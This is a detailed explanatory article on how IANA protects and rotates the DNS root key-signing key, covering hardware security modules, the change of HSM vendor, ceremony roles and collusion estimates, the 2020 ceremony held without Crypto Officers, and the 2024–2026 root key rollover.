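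With threshold signing, bad firmware in one holder's device exposes only one share, and each holder can refuse to sign a particular message. The Crypto Officers instead unlock the module, which then signs whatever the laptop sends, so IANA's policy requires enough of them to stay in the room while the module is active.

IANA has some protection against tampering between uses. When staff put a Luna into storage mode, it outputs a fingerprint computed from its firmware, settings and memory. If the fingerprint doesn't match when they take it out of storage mode, the module erases its contents. This should detect a clumsy alteration, but the module computes the fingerprint itself, so malicious firmware might be able to fake the expected fingerprint. The officers also rely on the numbered tamper-evident bags that hold the module between ceremonies. Pavez estimated that demonstrating the chain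 of custody takes up about 80% of a ceremony.

### Backing up a key that stays inside

A key in an HSM still needs backups, and makers offer two main ways to copy it without exposing it.

The Keyper exports the signing key in wrapped form, encrypted with a second key called the Storage Master Key, and writes the result to a smartcard. Someone who steals the card gets only encrypted data. To restore the signing key, another Keyper needs both the card and the Storage Master Key, which IANA has split into seven shares, any five of which can reconstruct it. IANA makes two backup cards for each site.

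The Luna uses cloning, in which one module sends the key directly to another over an encrypted channel. To start the transfer, staff connect both modules to the same laptop and present the officers' credential and a domain credential, which must be the same on both modules. For backups, the receiving device is a special Luna that can store keys but can't sign with them. Staff then have only a small number of devices to keep track of, with no encrypted file. But the firmware in both modules has to work correctly, and both modules have to come from the same maker.

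The switch to cloning also changed what the credentials protect. ICANN planned to give the domain credential to the Crypto Officers with a threshold of three, and to seven Recovery Key Share Holders, who keep shares for emergencies, with a threshold of five. The officers have everything that cloning requires, so three of them can copy the key if they can get to the modules, regardless of the recovery holders' threshold. The new credentials are also identical at both sites. ICANN considered this acceptable because each officer has a deposit-box key at only one site, so the deposit-box locks now provide some of the protection that separate credentials used to provide.

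### When the maker leaves the business

In March 2023, Ultra Intelligence & Communications, which made the Keyper, gave a year's notice that it would stop selling the device. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) reported in April that there would be no successor and that a Keyper could not transfer a key to another maker's module.

IANA had been about to create a new root key on its Keypers, and it went ahead two weeks later because not having a new key would have limited its options. It had planned to use this key, KSK-2023, from about 2025 to 2029, but Ultra's support was due to end in March 2025. According to Ultra Intelligence & Communications' *KeyperPLUS Hardware Security Module* (2023), Ultra extended its support by two years after hearing from customers, but this was still not long enough. In July 2023, Mitchell said in *Root Zone KSK Rollover and HSM Update* that IANA would hold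 off publishing the key and would probably abandon it. KSK-2023 never went into use.

Abandoning it did little harm, because no software trusted it yet. The bigger problem was that KSK-2017, the key in use across the internet, was also stuck inside Keypers. IANA bought spare modules and looked into replacing the batteries in old ones to keep using KSK-2017 until a replacement took over.

IANA tested two other modules, the Thales Luna USB HSM 7 and one from Utimaco, against its ceremony procedures. It found both suitable but preferred the Luna because its built-in screen makes its operation easier to follow and it has a dedicated backup device. On 26 April 2024, about nine months after Mitchell's message, staff introduced the first Lunas and generated KSK-2024 on them. The new key was scheduled to enter use in October 2026, replacing KSK-2017.

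### From level 4 to level 3

The Luna did not meet IANA's earlier rules, which required a FIPS 140-2 level 4 module. IANA's policy now also accepts FIPS 140-3 level 3, even if the module's certificate is still under review, as the Luna's was when IANA chose it. Thales had the certificate by 2025 (Ray, 2025).

ICANN considered active tamper monitoring the main difference between levels 3 and 4. A module with this feature can detect a break-in and erase its keys even when it is switched off, but it needs a battery. The Luna instead has its circuits embedded in hard epoxy, and Pavez said that removing the epoxy would wreck the module. StJohns objected that a module could stop working while its key remained recoverable, and that an unpowered Luna apparently could not wipe its storage. Pavez confirmed that it couldn't. He said that each module would hold only one key, and that when staff retired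 that key, they would delete it, dismantle the module during a ceremony and have the parts shredded.

This protects the key after its working life, but not if someone steals a module before then. ICANN argued that a long-life battery can be a single point of failure, and that it would respond to a physical break-in in the same way whether the module was level 3 or level 4. The first argument is reasonable, but the second is weaker because the danger in the meantime would differ even if the response might be the same. Software around the world takes time to switch to a new root key, and until it does, a thief who had extracted the old one from a Luna could forge signatures. A working level 4 module should have erased the key when he broke in.

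StJohns pointed out that another Luna model could erase the key that encrypts its stored keys if someone tampered with it. Ultra's exit forced IANA to choose a replacement, but more protective hardware was available, so the choice of a level 3 device also reflected IANA's judgement about safes, batteries and ceremonies. The Keyper was the only viable product with an overall level 4 rating when IANA selected it, so requiring level 4 effectively tied the root to one manufacturer. According to the policy's change log, IANA revised the rule on 15 March 2024, about two weeks after it had announced the Luna.

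### Depending on a supplier

Ultra's decision also forced ICANN to renew a separate certificate authority earlier than planned, according to ICANN's *TMCH-CA Recertification Initial Notice* (2023). Verisign, which operates the Zone Signing Key, the working key that signs the root zone's data every day, used Ultra's modules too. *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025) announced that Verisign would switch to Thales that July. Verisign kept the previous quarter's key published for 80 days instead of the usual ten so that it could return to the old hardware if necessary. The root's two main keys, run by different organisations, have therefore moved from one shared supplier to another. A serious flaw in firmware common to both sets of Thales modules could threaten both keys at once.

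The rule that a key can't leave its module protects the key from thieves but also ties the key's owner to the module's vendor. In 2015, IANA replaced its modules with a newer Keyper model and could transfer the root key because the vendor was the same. In the 2023 discussion, Olaf Kolkman of the Internet Society asked whether buying from several vendors would protect against a faulty batch of parts. Frederico Neves replied that many vendors support the same signing commands but offer no way to move a non-exportable key between their products.

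Aaron, an IANA employee, thought Thales was unlikely to leave the business too, given its size in the HSM market. He said the modules should last far longer than any one root key, so if Thales did leave, IANA would have time to find another supplier and switch at the next planned key change. This seems to be IANA's best protection, as long as it changes the key regularly. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) gives the interval as three years, and IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists six new modules and another new key for April 2027.

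StJohns suggested two ways to become less dependent on any one HSM maker. He once needed a root key that would last more than 20 years, across several generations of hardware. His team generated keys outside the HSM, encrypted the private key, split the encryption key by Shamir's method and printed everything on archival paper, so that they could load the key into any suitable module. They built the computer for this from parts bought at a randomly chosen shop, to make sabotage harder. They worried most about the printer, because it might keep a copy in its memory, and considered shredding the printer. The method replaces trust in a maker with trust in the people and equipment present when the key is outside an HSM.

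He also suggested dropping the central HSM and using Shoup's threshold RSA scheme, which would suit the root because its existing key is already RSA. StJohns had written a DNSSEC signing tool on this principle in about 2005. Shareholders could keep their shares on devices from different makers, so if one maker left the market or shipped faulty firmware, it would not necessarily affect them all. His proposal still needed a dealer, but IANA would have to trust the dealer's machine only once, rather than trust an HSM for every signature.

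## How a DNS root key-signing ceremony works

To protect the root key, the computers that use it never connect to a network. NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* explains that people therefore have to gather periodically to make new signatures. The latest gathering, Ceremony 63, took place on 12 November 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia. Participants spent an afternoon signing a short list of public keys for the first three months of 2027.

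### From the root key to a website

When someone visits example.org, a server called a resolver looks up the site's address. If the resolver checks DNSSEC signatures, it needs a trust anchor, which Bailey and Hoffman (2025) say must be configured in advance. This is the public half of the root's KSK. From there, the resolver works down to the website:

| What the resolver checks | Key that signed it |
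|---|---|
| The root's list of keys, including its ZSK | The root's KSK, which the resolver already trusts |
| A fingerprint of .org's KSK | The root's ZSK |
| .org's list of keys | .org's KSK |
| A fingerprint of example.org's KSK | .org's ZSK |
| example.org's list of keys | example.org's KSK |
| The address of example.org | example.org's ZSK |

Twelve organisations run the servers that distribute copies of the root zone. The data comes with its signatures, so a resolver can detect a false copy from any of these servers. The chain of signatures shows that an answer is the one the domain name's managers published, but not who is behind the name.

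The fingerprints in the root zone are as sensitive as the keys. IANA checks each new fingerprint against the keys that the domain publishes, and Verisign then adds it to the zone and signs it with the ZSK. The ceremonies don't cover this step. Someone who controlled the ZSK could replace .org's fingerprint with their own and forge everything under .org without access to the KSK.

### Why the root has two keys

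The root uses a separate zone-signing key (ZSK), although a single key could sign everything, because the root zone changes so often that Verisign signs it daily. Gathering three volunteers and opening two safes each time would be impractical, so the ZSK has to be available to computers in daily use, which makes it easier to attack.

Verisign limits this risk by replacing the ZSK every three months. Resolvers learn the ZSK from the root's list of keys, so they accept a new one as soon as the KSK has signed a list that includes it. Replacing the KSK is much harder, because every resolver that checks signatures needs a new trust anchor. IANA used the first KSK for eight years before replacing it.

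IANA needs to sign with the KSK only when the list of keys changes, so it usually holds four ceremonies a year, alternating between Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. It could hold fewer by signing further ahead, as it did during the pandemic, when it produced nine months of signatures at a time. But someone who stole those signatures along with the ZSKs they cover could forge root data for longer.

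IANA manages the key-signing key (KSK) and Verisign manages the zone-signing key (ZSK), and nobody who helps control one may help control the other. Verisign can't keep using a ZSK, or introduce a new one, unless IANA keeps approving its keys at the ceremonies. Forgery still doesn't require both organisations, because the current ZSK is enough.

### Who takes part

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides access to the KSK among several roles:

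| Role | Number of people | What they control or do |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | At least two per site | Runs the ceremony and keeps the guard key, which helps to open every officer's deposit box |
| Internal witness | At least two per site | Accompanies the administrator and attests that everyone followed the procedure |
| Safe security controller 1 | Two per site | Knows the combination of the equipment safe, which holds the HSMs and backups |
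| Safe security controller 2 | Two per site | Knows the combination of the credentials safe, which holds the deposit boxes |
| Crypto Officer | Seven per site | Has the key to one deposit box |
| Recovery Key Share Holder | Seven in total | Keeps one share of the key that protects the backups |
| External witness, such as an auditor | No fixed number | Observes, under escort |

The administrator can enter the safe room with a witness, but neither knows the combinations. The controllers, who do, can't enter without an escort. The Crypto Officers and Recovery Key Share Holders, together called Trusted Community Representatives, have no ties to ICANN, IANA or Verisign. They need an escort everywhere in the facility, and no contract obliges them to attend.

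According to ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), reaching and activating an HSM takes at least seven people: an administrator, an internal witness, one controller for each safe and three Crypto Officers. IANA's procedure specifies nine at a signing, adding a second internal witness and a system administrator who deals with equipment faults. The extra two are presumably there because the ceremony room and the safe room each need two authorised people whenever anyone is inside. When the administrator and one witness go into the safe room, the other two can stay in the ceremony room with the visitors.

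The Recovery Key Share Holders don't normally take part in the ceremonies. They keep their shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places in different regions, and prove once a year that they still have them. IANA would need five of the seven shares to restore the backups if, for instance, every working HSM failed.

### An afternoon in Culpeper

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) lists a single objective, to sign the zone-signing key (ZSK) for the first quarter of 2027. IANA scheduled the ceremony from 1 p.m. to 5:30 p.m. and kept the next day free in case something went wrong. A ceremony follows a detailed script, which must include certain steps required by IANA's procedure.

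The administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room, a cage reachable only from the ceremony room. One controller opens the equipment safe so they can take out an HSM and the signing laptop. The other opens the credentials safe. Each Crypto Officer then unlocks a deposit box together with the administrator and takes out a credential.

The HSM and the credentials are in tamper-evident bags, which show damage if someone opens them. A thief could move the contents to a new bag, so each bag has a serial number that people can compare with the record of the previous ceremony. This check relies on the bags being hard to open undetected and the records being accurate, and it can't reveal a fault that was in the equipment before it was first bagged.

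Back in the ceremony room, staff start the laptop from a read-only DVD. IANA publishes a copy of the operating system and its hash, so outsiders can examine the software and participants can check that they have the same version. The laptop has no network connection to get the time from, so the administrator sets its clock by hand. Accuracy matters because signatures have start and end dates.

Three officers use their credentials to activate the HSM. At Ceremony 63, recording from the HSM began at 1:51 p.m., judging by the names of the published log files.

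Staff then plug in a USB drive with Verisign's key signing request, a file containing the lists of public keys that Verisign wants the KSK to sign. Verisign prepares the request a month or two ahead and signs each list with the ZSK to prove it has the matching private key. The program on the laptop checks the file, then displays its contents and its hash.

Before signing, the participants compare hashes in case someone substituted another file on the way from Verisign. Duane Wessels of Verisign describes the check in CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*. A program turns the 256-bit hash into 32 words, such as "ringbolt", "sardonic" and "preshrunk". A Verisign employee, whose identity and employment the others have confirmed, reads out the words for the file that Verisign sent, and everyone else compares them with the words on the screen. Words of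 two and three syllables alternate, so people are likely to notice if the reader skips one.

If the words match, the file on the laptop is almost certainly the one Verisign sent. The check can't show that Verisign's own systems were sound when they produced the file. It also doesn't help much if someone has tampered with the laptop, which could display the right words and send different keys to the HSM. To guard against such tampering, the participants depend on the published software and on whoever checked the DVD.

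The administrator then tells the program to sign. A normal ceremony needs one run of the program, but Ceremony 63, held while the root was changing to KSK-2024, had four, the first at 2:25 p.m. and the last at 2:39 p.m. A timetable from DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators and researchers, set the revocation of the old key for 11 January 2027, within the quarter that the ceremony covered. Judging by the log names, one run prepared the next phase of the change, another extended the current phase, and the other two prepared ways of backing out. Verisign can therefore proceed, delay or back out during the quarter without waiting for another ceremony.

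IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) shows the same pattern. The August ceremony took about two hours to reach its first signing run, and the four runs began within 16 minutes of each other.

The program saves the signatures to a USB drive. Three officers' credentials are then used to deactivate the HSM, preferably ones that weren't used to activate it, so that more of the credentials get tested. Before anyone leaves, the participants seal the equipment and credentials in new bags, sign the bags and return them to the safes. IANA usually sends the signatures to Verisign the next day, and Verisign checks them against the published trust anchor before using them. IANA later publishes the script with the participants' notes, the logs and video from three cameras.

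Few ceremonies follow the script exactly. One Crypto Officer wrote on the blog of LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that Ceremony 57, in April 2025, was the first in two years without an exception to the script. An exception might be a failed credential or a stuck lock. The administrator consults the internal witness before deciding what to do, and IANA documents each exception as an incident.

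### What a Crypto Officer takes home

Each Crypto Officer takes home a metal key to a deposit box that holds the officer's credential. Opening the box also requires the administrator's guard key, as in the original design described in *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (Schlyter, 2010). A thief who steals an officer's key therefore has only one of the two keys needed to open one box. The box is in a safe, inside a cage in a guarded building, and IANA can change the lock before the thief reaches it.

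IANA publishes the PIN that all the smartcards share, which makes clear that security doesn't depend on it. Its policy doesn't give a reason, but a secret PIN would add little protection to a card that never leaves the facility, and it could cause a ceremony to fail. Each site hosts about two ceremonies a year, so officers would rarely use their PINs and could forget them. If only three officers came and each had a 10% chance of having forgotten, 27% of ceremonies would stall. Officers would start writing their PINs down, and even those who didn't would have to type them in front of witnesses and cameras.

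The security comes from the physical barriers and the number of people needed to get past them. ICANN says it chose the combinations of people so that the chance of finding a group willing to collude is below one in a million, assuming 5% of trusted people are dishonest. With the minimum staff at one site, each role has two people, and the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is 9.75%. Thieves would need an accomplice in each of the four staff roles, and the chance of that is 0.0975⁴, or about one in 11,000. They would also need at least three of the seven officers to be dishonest, which has a probability of 0.38%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about one in three million.

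The estimate treats these people as independent, but those in staff roles work for the same organisation, and its management could give them all the same order. If they all obeyed, the officers would be the only protection left in the calculation, and the chance of finding three willing officers is about one in 266.

Even that may overstate the barrier. IANA's procedure allows staff to force a deposit box open if the officer's key is unavailable. If all the staff involved colluded, they could break into three boxes and, since the PIN is public, activate the HSM without any officers. They would leave broken locks and torn bags, and would have to explain the access logs and video. The officers' boxes therefore protect mainly against secret use of the key. This fits IANA's policy, which calls "undetected theft, tampering, or unauthorized use" of the private key completely unacceptable.

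### The story of the seven keyholders

There are 21 keyholders, in three groups of seven, despite the popular story that seven people hold the keys to the internet. None of these groups can use the root key without ICANN's staff. Three Crypto Officers couldn't sign anything outside the building with their metal keys. Five Recovery Key Share Holders could rebuild the key that decrypts the backups, but they would still need the backups themselves, which are in the equipment safes.

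The keyholders couldn't easily shut the system down, either. Five of the seven officers at one site could block a ceremony there by staying away, but IANA could move it to the other site, which has its own HSMs and officers. Blocking both sites would take ten officers, five from each. Even then, staff could force the boxes open, as they could if the officers had lost their keys.

A long enough halt would still do serious damage, because the KSK's existing signatures would expire and resolvers that check DNSSEC would start rejecting answers. Resolvers that don't check it would be unaffected. IANA has some time to prevent this, because it must hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter it covers. If the participants discovered at the ceremony that the KSK was gone, IANA would have two days to create and publish a temporary replacement. Resolver operators would then have at least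 30 days to install it. Ceremony 63 allowed more time because it took place 50 days before the new quarter.

The keyholders' authority is narrow. Policy allows the KSK to be used only to sign the root's list of keys and to prove that IANA has the private key. The ceremonies don't determine who runs .org or whether a website stays online. Someone who stole the KSK could approve a false ZSK and, through it, false answers for any domain. But the real root servers would still serve the real data, so the thief would also need a way to get the false answers to victims.

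### How long a signature lasts

A resolver accepts any signature from a key it trusts during the signature's validity period. DNSSEC has no way to revoke a single signature made by mistake, so the signature remains valid until it expires. IANA allows each KSK signature to be valid for at most 21 days and to expire no more than 180 days in the future. Under special rules for disasters, IANA can sign further ahead and withhold the extra signatures until they fall within the 180-day limit.

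To cover a quarter, the ceremony signs nine lists of keys, one for each ten-day period. Each signature's validity period overlaps the next by 11 days, so a new signature is available well before the old one expires. In CircleID's example from the last quarter of 2022, the signatures started on 1 October, 11 October and so on, and the last expired on 10 January 2023. On the same pattern, the signatures from Ceremony 63 run from 1 January to 12 April 2027.

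The short validity periods help most if someone steals the ZSK. The thief can use it only with a KSK signature over it, and the published signature expires within 21 days. But Verisign already holds the signatures for the rest of the quarter, and a thief who also gets those can keep using the key into the following quarter. This is a good reason for ICANN's rule that signatures for future use stay confidential. The surplus signatures from the back-out runs need the same protection.

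A compromised ceremony could enable attacks for longer than 21 days. Suppose an attacker slipped their own key into all nine lists and got a copy of the resulting signatures. Verisign should notice the extra key when it checks the file, and could refuse to publish the lists. But the attacker could still use the copy against any resolver they could feed false answers to. They would switch to the next signature as each one expired, and the nine together would last 101 days. After that, they would need to corrupt another ceremony.

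Even this limit depends on the signing software. IANA's policy sets the dates when each signature is valid, but the HSM signs whatever the laptop sends it. A tampered laptop could request a signature valid for ten years. If nobody noticed before the signature left the room, the attacker could use it until resolvers stopped trusting the KSK.

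## Emergency access to the root key

For ten years, IANA fixed every problem at a root ceremony on the same day. Then in February 2020 the participants couldn't open a safe, and in April most of them couldn't reach the building. IANA still completed the signing both times, though no Crypto Officers were in the room in April.

### The safe that would not open

IANA had planned Ceremony 40 for 12 February 2020 in El Segundo, to make the root's signatures for April to June. The day before, while staff were fitting newer locks, one of the safes would not open. According to *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020), a presentation by IANA's head, Kim Davies, the lock accepted the combination but the bolt did not move. At first, staff had to consider whether the controller had misremembered the combination or misdialed it, because the dial is tricky to use.

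IANA could have moved the ceremony to Culpeper, which *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) called a complete replica. Instead, a locksmith drilled into the safe, which took about 20 hours over two days, partly because the drilling triggered the safe's anti-burglary features. The staff worried that the officers would have to fly home before the safe was open, leaving the ceremony without a quorum.

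The ceremony took place four days late but still about six weeks before anyone needed the new signatures, so the delay did no harm. But it showed that a skilled person with a drill can open a safe in about two days. That is long enough for guards to notice a burglar, but the safe won't stop people who are allowed to be in the room.

### A ceremony without the officers

Ceremony 41 was due in Culpeper on 23 April. By the end of March, Moonesamy (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, one of the community representatives, was reporting that his country had suspended flights abroad. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) record four options, in order of preference:

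| Option | Who would sign | When ICANN would move to the next option |
|---|---|---|
| A | The normal quorum in Culpeper | If IANA's head was not confident that it could go ahead |
| B | Culpeper's three US-based officers, on another date | If ICANN's president was not confident in it, or it could not happen by 8 May |
| C | Staff from the Los Angeles area, in El Segundo, with no officers present | If it could not happen by 19 June and the Board agreed |
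| D | Nobody | Last resort |

A single sick officer would have stopped Option B. Option D meant leaving the root unsigned. ICANN would have had to persuade resolver operators worldwide to turn off DNSSEC checking before the existing signatures ran out in July, and it expected widespread outages because many would not do so in time. Davies's team also considered changing the date and appointing new representatives who could still travel.

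ICANN settled on option C, but the staff still needed three officers' credentials, which were in locked deposit boxes. In late March, Davies told a mailing list of DNS operators that the officers could send in their box keys or the staff could drill the boxes. IANA had already drilled the boxes of two officers who had resigned. Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement.

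Four officers, one more than the quorum, agreed to hand over their keys. Domain Incite reported that they wrapped the keys in opaque material, put them in tamper-evident bags and mailed them to four different employees. An internal ICANN committee had revised the practice statement, the document that governs use of the key, on 6 April. The Board approved the plan on 16 April.

A week later, seven staff members of ICANN or its IANA affiliate carried out the ceremony in El Segundo. The officers followed on a private video call and could interrupt. IANA postponed replacing two representatives and installing a new HSM to keep the agenda short. The file names in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) show three signing runs within 13 minutes, one for each of the next three quarters.

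With nine months of signatures instead of three, nobody had to meet again until about February 2021. ICANN had first considered six months but extended the period after hearing from the community. It kept the extra signatures itself and released them one quarter at a time. Pavez (2020) sent the last set to Verisign on 16 November.

### What the officers can prevent

ICANN's minutes state that the two facilities were "expressly designed to allow for staff-only ceremonies" after a disaster. If every officer had refused to send a key in April 2020, the staff could have drilled three boxes and signed anyway. The officers could have protested in public, and the auditor could have recorded an objection, but the cryptography would not have stopped the signing.

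In the cryptologists' election, by contrast, the board could not replace the lost key by a vote. For the root in 2020, only the Recovery Key Share Holders had a veto of that kind. If every HSM had failed, the staff could not have restored the backups without five of those holders, even if the policy had been changed. The Crypto Officers' veto over the working key depended on locks, rules and the presence of witnesses.

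Using surrogates also weakened a rule about independence. When ICANN recruited the first representatives, IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) excluded anyone affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or the US Department of Commerce. In April 2020, people from ICANN held the officers' keys as well as filling the staff roles.

ICANN's estimate of the risk of collusion assumes that people act independently, so it would not account for the effect of replacing seven officers with four surrogates who share an employer. By that method, the chance of finding three willing accomplices falls from about one in 266 among the officers to one in 2,100 among the surrogates, even though the employer could have instructed all four surrogates at once.

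### The case for emergency access

The main argument for letting staff act alone is that someone must keep signing the root. Ceremony 41 is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because four officers cooperated. Even if signing had cryptographically required shares from three officers, they could have mailed those shares to Los Angeles as they mailed their keys. Emergency access matters when fewer than three officers can be reached, or when they can neither travel nor use the post. ICANN then has to choose between a ceremony that outsiders can't block and a root that nobody can sign. Because millions of people depend on resolvers that check the signatures, it seems reasonable to keep emergency access.

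Davies also argued in the presentation that although IANA regards any unauthorised access as bad, "undetected access is what we are primarily designing against", because IANA can replace the key if it knows about a break-in. Drilled boxes are hard to overlook, so IANA would probably know. When Myasoedov argued that the representatives were the only source of confidence, Davies (2020) replied that anyone could watch the proceedings and that an outside firm audited them.

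But replacing the key takes time, and a thief could use the old one in the meantime. The argument also fits a burglary better than an emergency ceremony. When ICANN announces that its staff will sign alone and streams the event, there is no secret access to detect. Outsiders need to know whether the emergency is real, and they can't learn that from video of the ceremony.

### Who declares an emergency

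Davies acknowledged that the facilities allowed for operation without the officers, but that the exact conditions "had not been well defined", so ICANN wrote them during the crisis. In late March, it was focusing on a staff-only ceremony before its committee had revised the practice statement.

ICANN's staff or Board also made every decision to move from one option to the next, and nobody outside ICANN had to agree. According to the minutes, changes to the procedures needed no formal public comment. ICANN did consult the representatives, the auditor, Verisign and several mailing lists, and the switch from six months to nine suggests that it listened.

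This did little damage in 2020, because anyone could see that flights had stopped. Another emergency might be much harder to check. ICANN might cite a confidential threat against the officers, or a government that wanted a particular signature might press ICANN to declare the officers unavailable. The people in the room would then be employees in a single country, under one management.

Clear conditions, written in advance, would help. They could require a majority of the absent officers to consent remotely, and allow staff to drill the boxes without consent only after trying and failing to reach the officers for a set number of days. ICANN could still break such a rule, but it would have to do so openly, rather than change the rule and then comply with the new version.

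### The 2008 plan to divide the key

Before the root had a key, the US government asked the public whether several organisations should share it. The question had been contentious since 2007, when news of a Department of Homeland Security report raised fears abroad that the US government would control the internet's "master keys", according to Syracuse University News. Kuerbis and Mueller (2007) responded in *Securing The Root* with a plan to distribute the authority to sign.

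In October 2008, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that authorised changes to the root zone, published six models for comment. NTIA's *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing* (2008) describes five in which a single organisation would hold the KSK. In the sixth, called "M of N", several organisations would generate the key together and each would keep a share. NTIA left the number of organisations and the threshold open.

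The notice also left open how the shares would work. It cites research on threshold RSA, in which the holders never rebuild the key, but the accompanying diagram, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, shows them using their shares to "reconstitute" it. Either way, an organisation with fewer shares than the threshold could not have signed by rewriting its own policy.

Verisign's *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008) also used the term M-of-N, but for a quorum enforced by hardware. Verisign would keep the whole key in an HSM in California. The twelve organisations that ran the root servers would each receive a plastic key and choose a PIN, and any five could authorise the HSM to sign. The plastic keys would identify their holders but contain no part of the signing key. The operators would meet once a year to approve twelve monthly signatures in advance.

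This would still have given outsiders a stronger position than the Crypto Officers have now. If the operators had taken their plastic keys home, Verisign's staff could not have obtained five of the keys by drilling open boxes in their own building. The staff would have had to defeat the HSM or persuade operators to hand over keys and PINs.

The Internet Governance Project (2008), an academic group, objected that only three of the twelve operators were based outside the United States, so the American operators could have signed without foreign support. A threshold of ten would have required at least one foreign operator, but it would also have let any three operators block a signature.

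### Why one organisation got the key

NTIA received more than 30 comments. Computerworld reported that most respondents wanted the root signed and that many preferred ICANN, a non-profit, to Verisign, a commercial company. Respondents disagreed about whether dividing the key was worth the trouble.

Reid (2008), a DNS specialist, supported the sixth model in *Response to NTIA NoI on DNSSEC-signing the DNS root*. He thought several of the models would work technically but this one was best politically, because it could prevent any one organisation or jurisdiction from controlling the key. He suggested the root server operators or the regional internet registries, which allocate internet addresses, as holders.

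Nominet, which runs .uk, argued that more operators would complicate the process without improving oversight. It wanted a single organisation to be clearly responsible, and favoured the model closest to ICANN's own proposal. The Internet Society (2008) likewise wanted as few organisations as possible to be able to cause delays. RIPE, a forum of European network operators, drew up a list of principles that Koch (2008) circulated for approval in *Call for Support*. The list said there was no technical reason to create a new organisation to oversee the signing.

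Other respondents cared more about speed. Seven DNS specialists wrote in *Comments regarding the signing of the DNSSEC root* (Hoffman, 2008) that it mattered little whether IANA or the root server operators signed, as long as someone already trusted did so soon. Several top-level domains had started signing on their own, and each one that published a separate trust anchor would make the later move to a single root key riskier. The Internet Society also said that signing should not wait for a decision about who shared the root key.

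By November 2009, ICANN and Verisign had a joint design, which was presented at a meeting of the IEPG (2009), an informal group of internet engineers. It divided the roles among ICANN, Verisign and community volunteers much as they are divided today. *DNSSEC for the Root Zone* (Davies, 2010) listed transparency, auditing and high security as the design requirements, but not the division of control among organisations.

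The design looks like a compromise. It gave the KSK one accountable operator, as Nominet had wanted, and put outsiders in the room to address some of the concern about control. It also avoided the negotiations that sharing a key among several organisations would have required. ICANN itself chose the outsiders from among volunteers.

In 2020, ICANN's own staff had to stand in for the officers, who were individual volunteers without deputies. If a root server operator had held the role instead, it could have sent any qualified employee who lived near enough to drive.

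After Ceremony 41, Davies asked whether it was still appropriate to depend on flying trusted people around the world, and whether IANA should rely more on sharing the key "logically". With threshold signing, the officers could have taken part from home in April 2020, and the staff could not have signed unless enough officers took part. But IANA would have had to protect and audit a device in each officer's home instead of two guarded rooms. At Ceremony 63, in November 2026, the officers still had to travel to Culpeper.

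## Replacing a key that the world relies on

When the officers met in Culpeper in November 2026, the root had been using a new Key Signing Key (KSK), KSK-2024, for a month. IANA had replaced the key only twice since 2010.

Geoff Huston of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific, explains in *Rolling the root key* (2026) that the longer a key stays in use, the longer an attacker has to break it. But if breaking the key would take today's computers far more than a lifetime, keeping it for eight years instead of three makes little difference. A better reason to rotate is that someone may have stolen the key unnoticed, and replacing it eventually makes the stolen copy useless. Huston also wants operators to change keys regularly for practice, because an operator who has never changed one will be slow to do it in an emergency.

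But changing a key can also break things. On 3 July 2026, Albania's communications authority tried to replace keys for .al, the country's top-level domain. The attempt went wrong, and resolvers that check DNSSEC signatures began rejecting answers for .al domains. According to Cloudflare, which runs a large public resolver, people using such resolvers couldn't reach the sites of Albania's government services, banks and media.

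Once the root zone, which is the parent of .al, lists the fingerprint of a new .al key, every resolver that trusts the root will accept that key. The root has no parent, so its new key has to be installed in every resolver that checks signatures, including those in phone companies, offices and home routers. IANA has no list of these resolvers and no control over them. Each of the first two root keys therefore stayed in use for about eight years, although IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* now sets three years as the ideal.

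### How a resolver learns a new root key

Michael StJohns, the engineer who later questioned IANA's choice of hardware, wrote RFC 5011, an internet standard for updating trust anchors automatically. The old key signs a list of keys that includes the new one, and resolvers wait 30 days before trusting the new key.

| Date | What IANA does | What a resolver following RFC 5011 does |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2025 | Adds KSK-2024 to the root's list of keys, still signed by KSK-2017 | Checks the signature and starts a 30-day timer |
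| 10 February 2025 | Nothing | Starts trusting KSK-2024 as well as KSK-2017 |
| 11 October 2026 | Signs the list with KSK-2024 only | Accepts the list, because it already trusts KSK-2024 |
| 11 January 2027 | Marks KSK-2017 as revoked | Stops trusting KSK-2017 permanently |
| 22 March 2027 | Removes KSK-2017 from the list | Nothing |

During the 30 days, the resolver fetches the list about once a day. If it gets a correctly signed list without the new key, it cancels the timer. It also has to save the timer and the new key so that they survive a restart. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) therefore advises administrators to check that the resolver has permission to write to the folder where it stores its keys.

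Removing a key from the list doesn't end trust in it, because a resolver can't distinguish a key its owner has retired from one an attacker has hidden. To end that trust, the owner has to publish a revocation signed with the key itself. IANA therefore needs KSK-2017 in January 2027, three months after the key stops signing the root's ordinary lists. If an owner loses a key before revoking it, resolvers will keep trusting it until somebody removes it from each one.

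The procedure also can't help a device that was switched off throughout the 21 months of publication. The first list it receives is signed only with a key it doesn't have. Its owner has to install a software update or get the key from IANA, which publishes its trust anchors in a file signed under a separate ICANN certificate. Either way, the device gets the new root key because it or its owner trusts some other key.

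### Stealing the succession

Because the old key is used to sign the new one, a thief who steals the old key can use it to introduce his own. Suppose he stole KSK-2017 in 2024 and controls a company's internet connection. He sends the company's resolver a list of keys that includes a KSK of his own, signed with the stolen key, and keeps doing so for 30 days. The resolver then trusts his key. If IANA later discovers the theft and revokes KSK-2017, the resolver stops trusting the stolen key but continues to trust the thief's.

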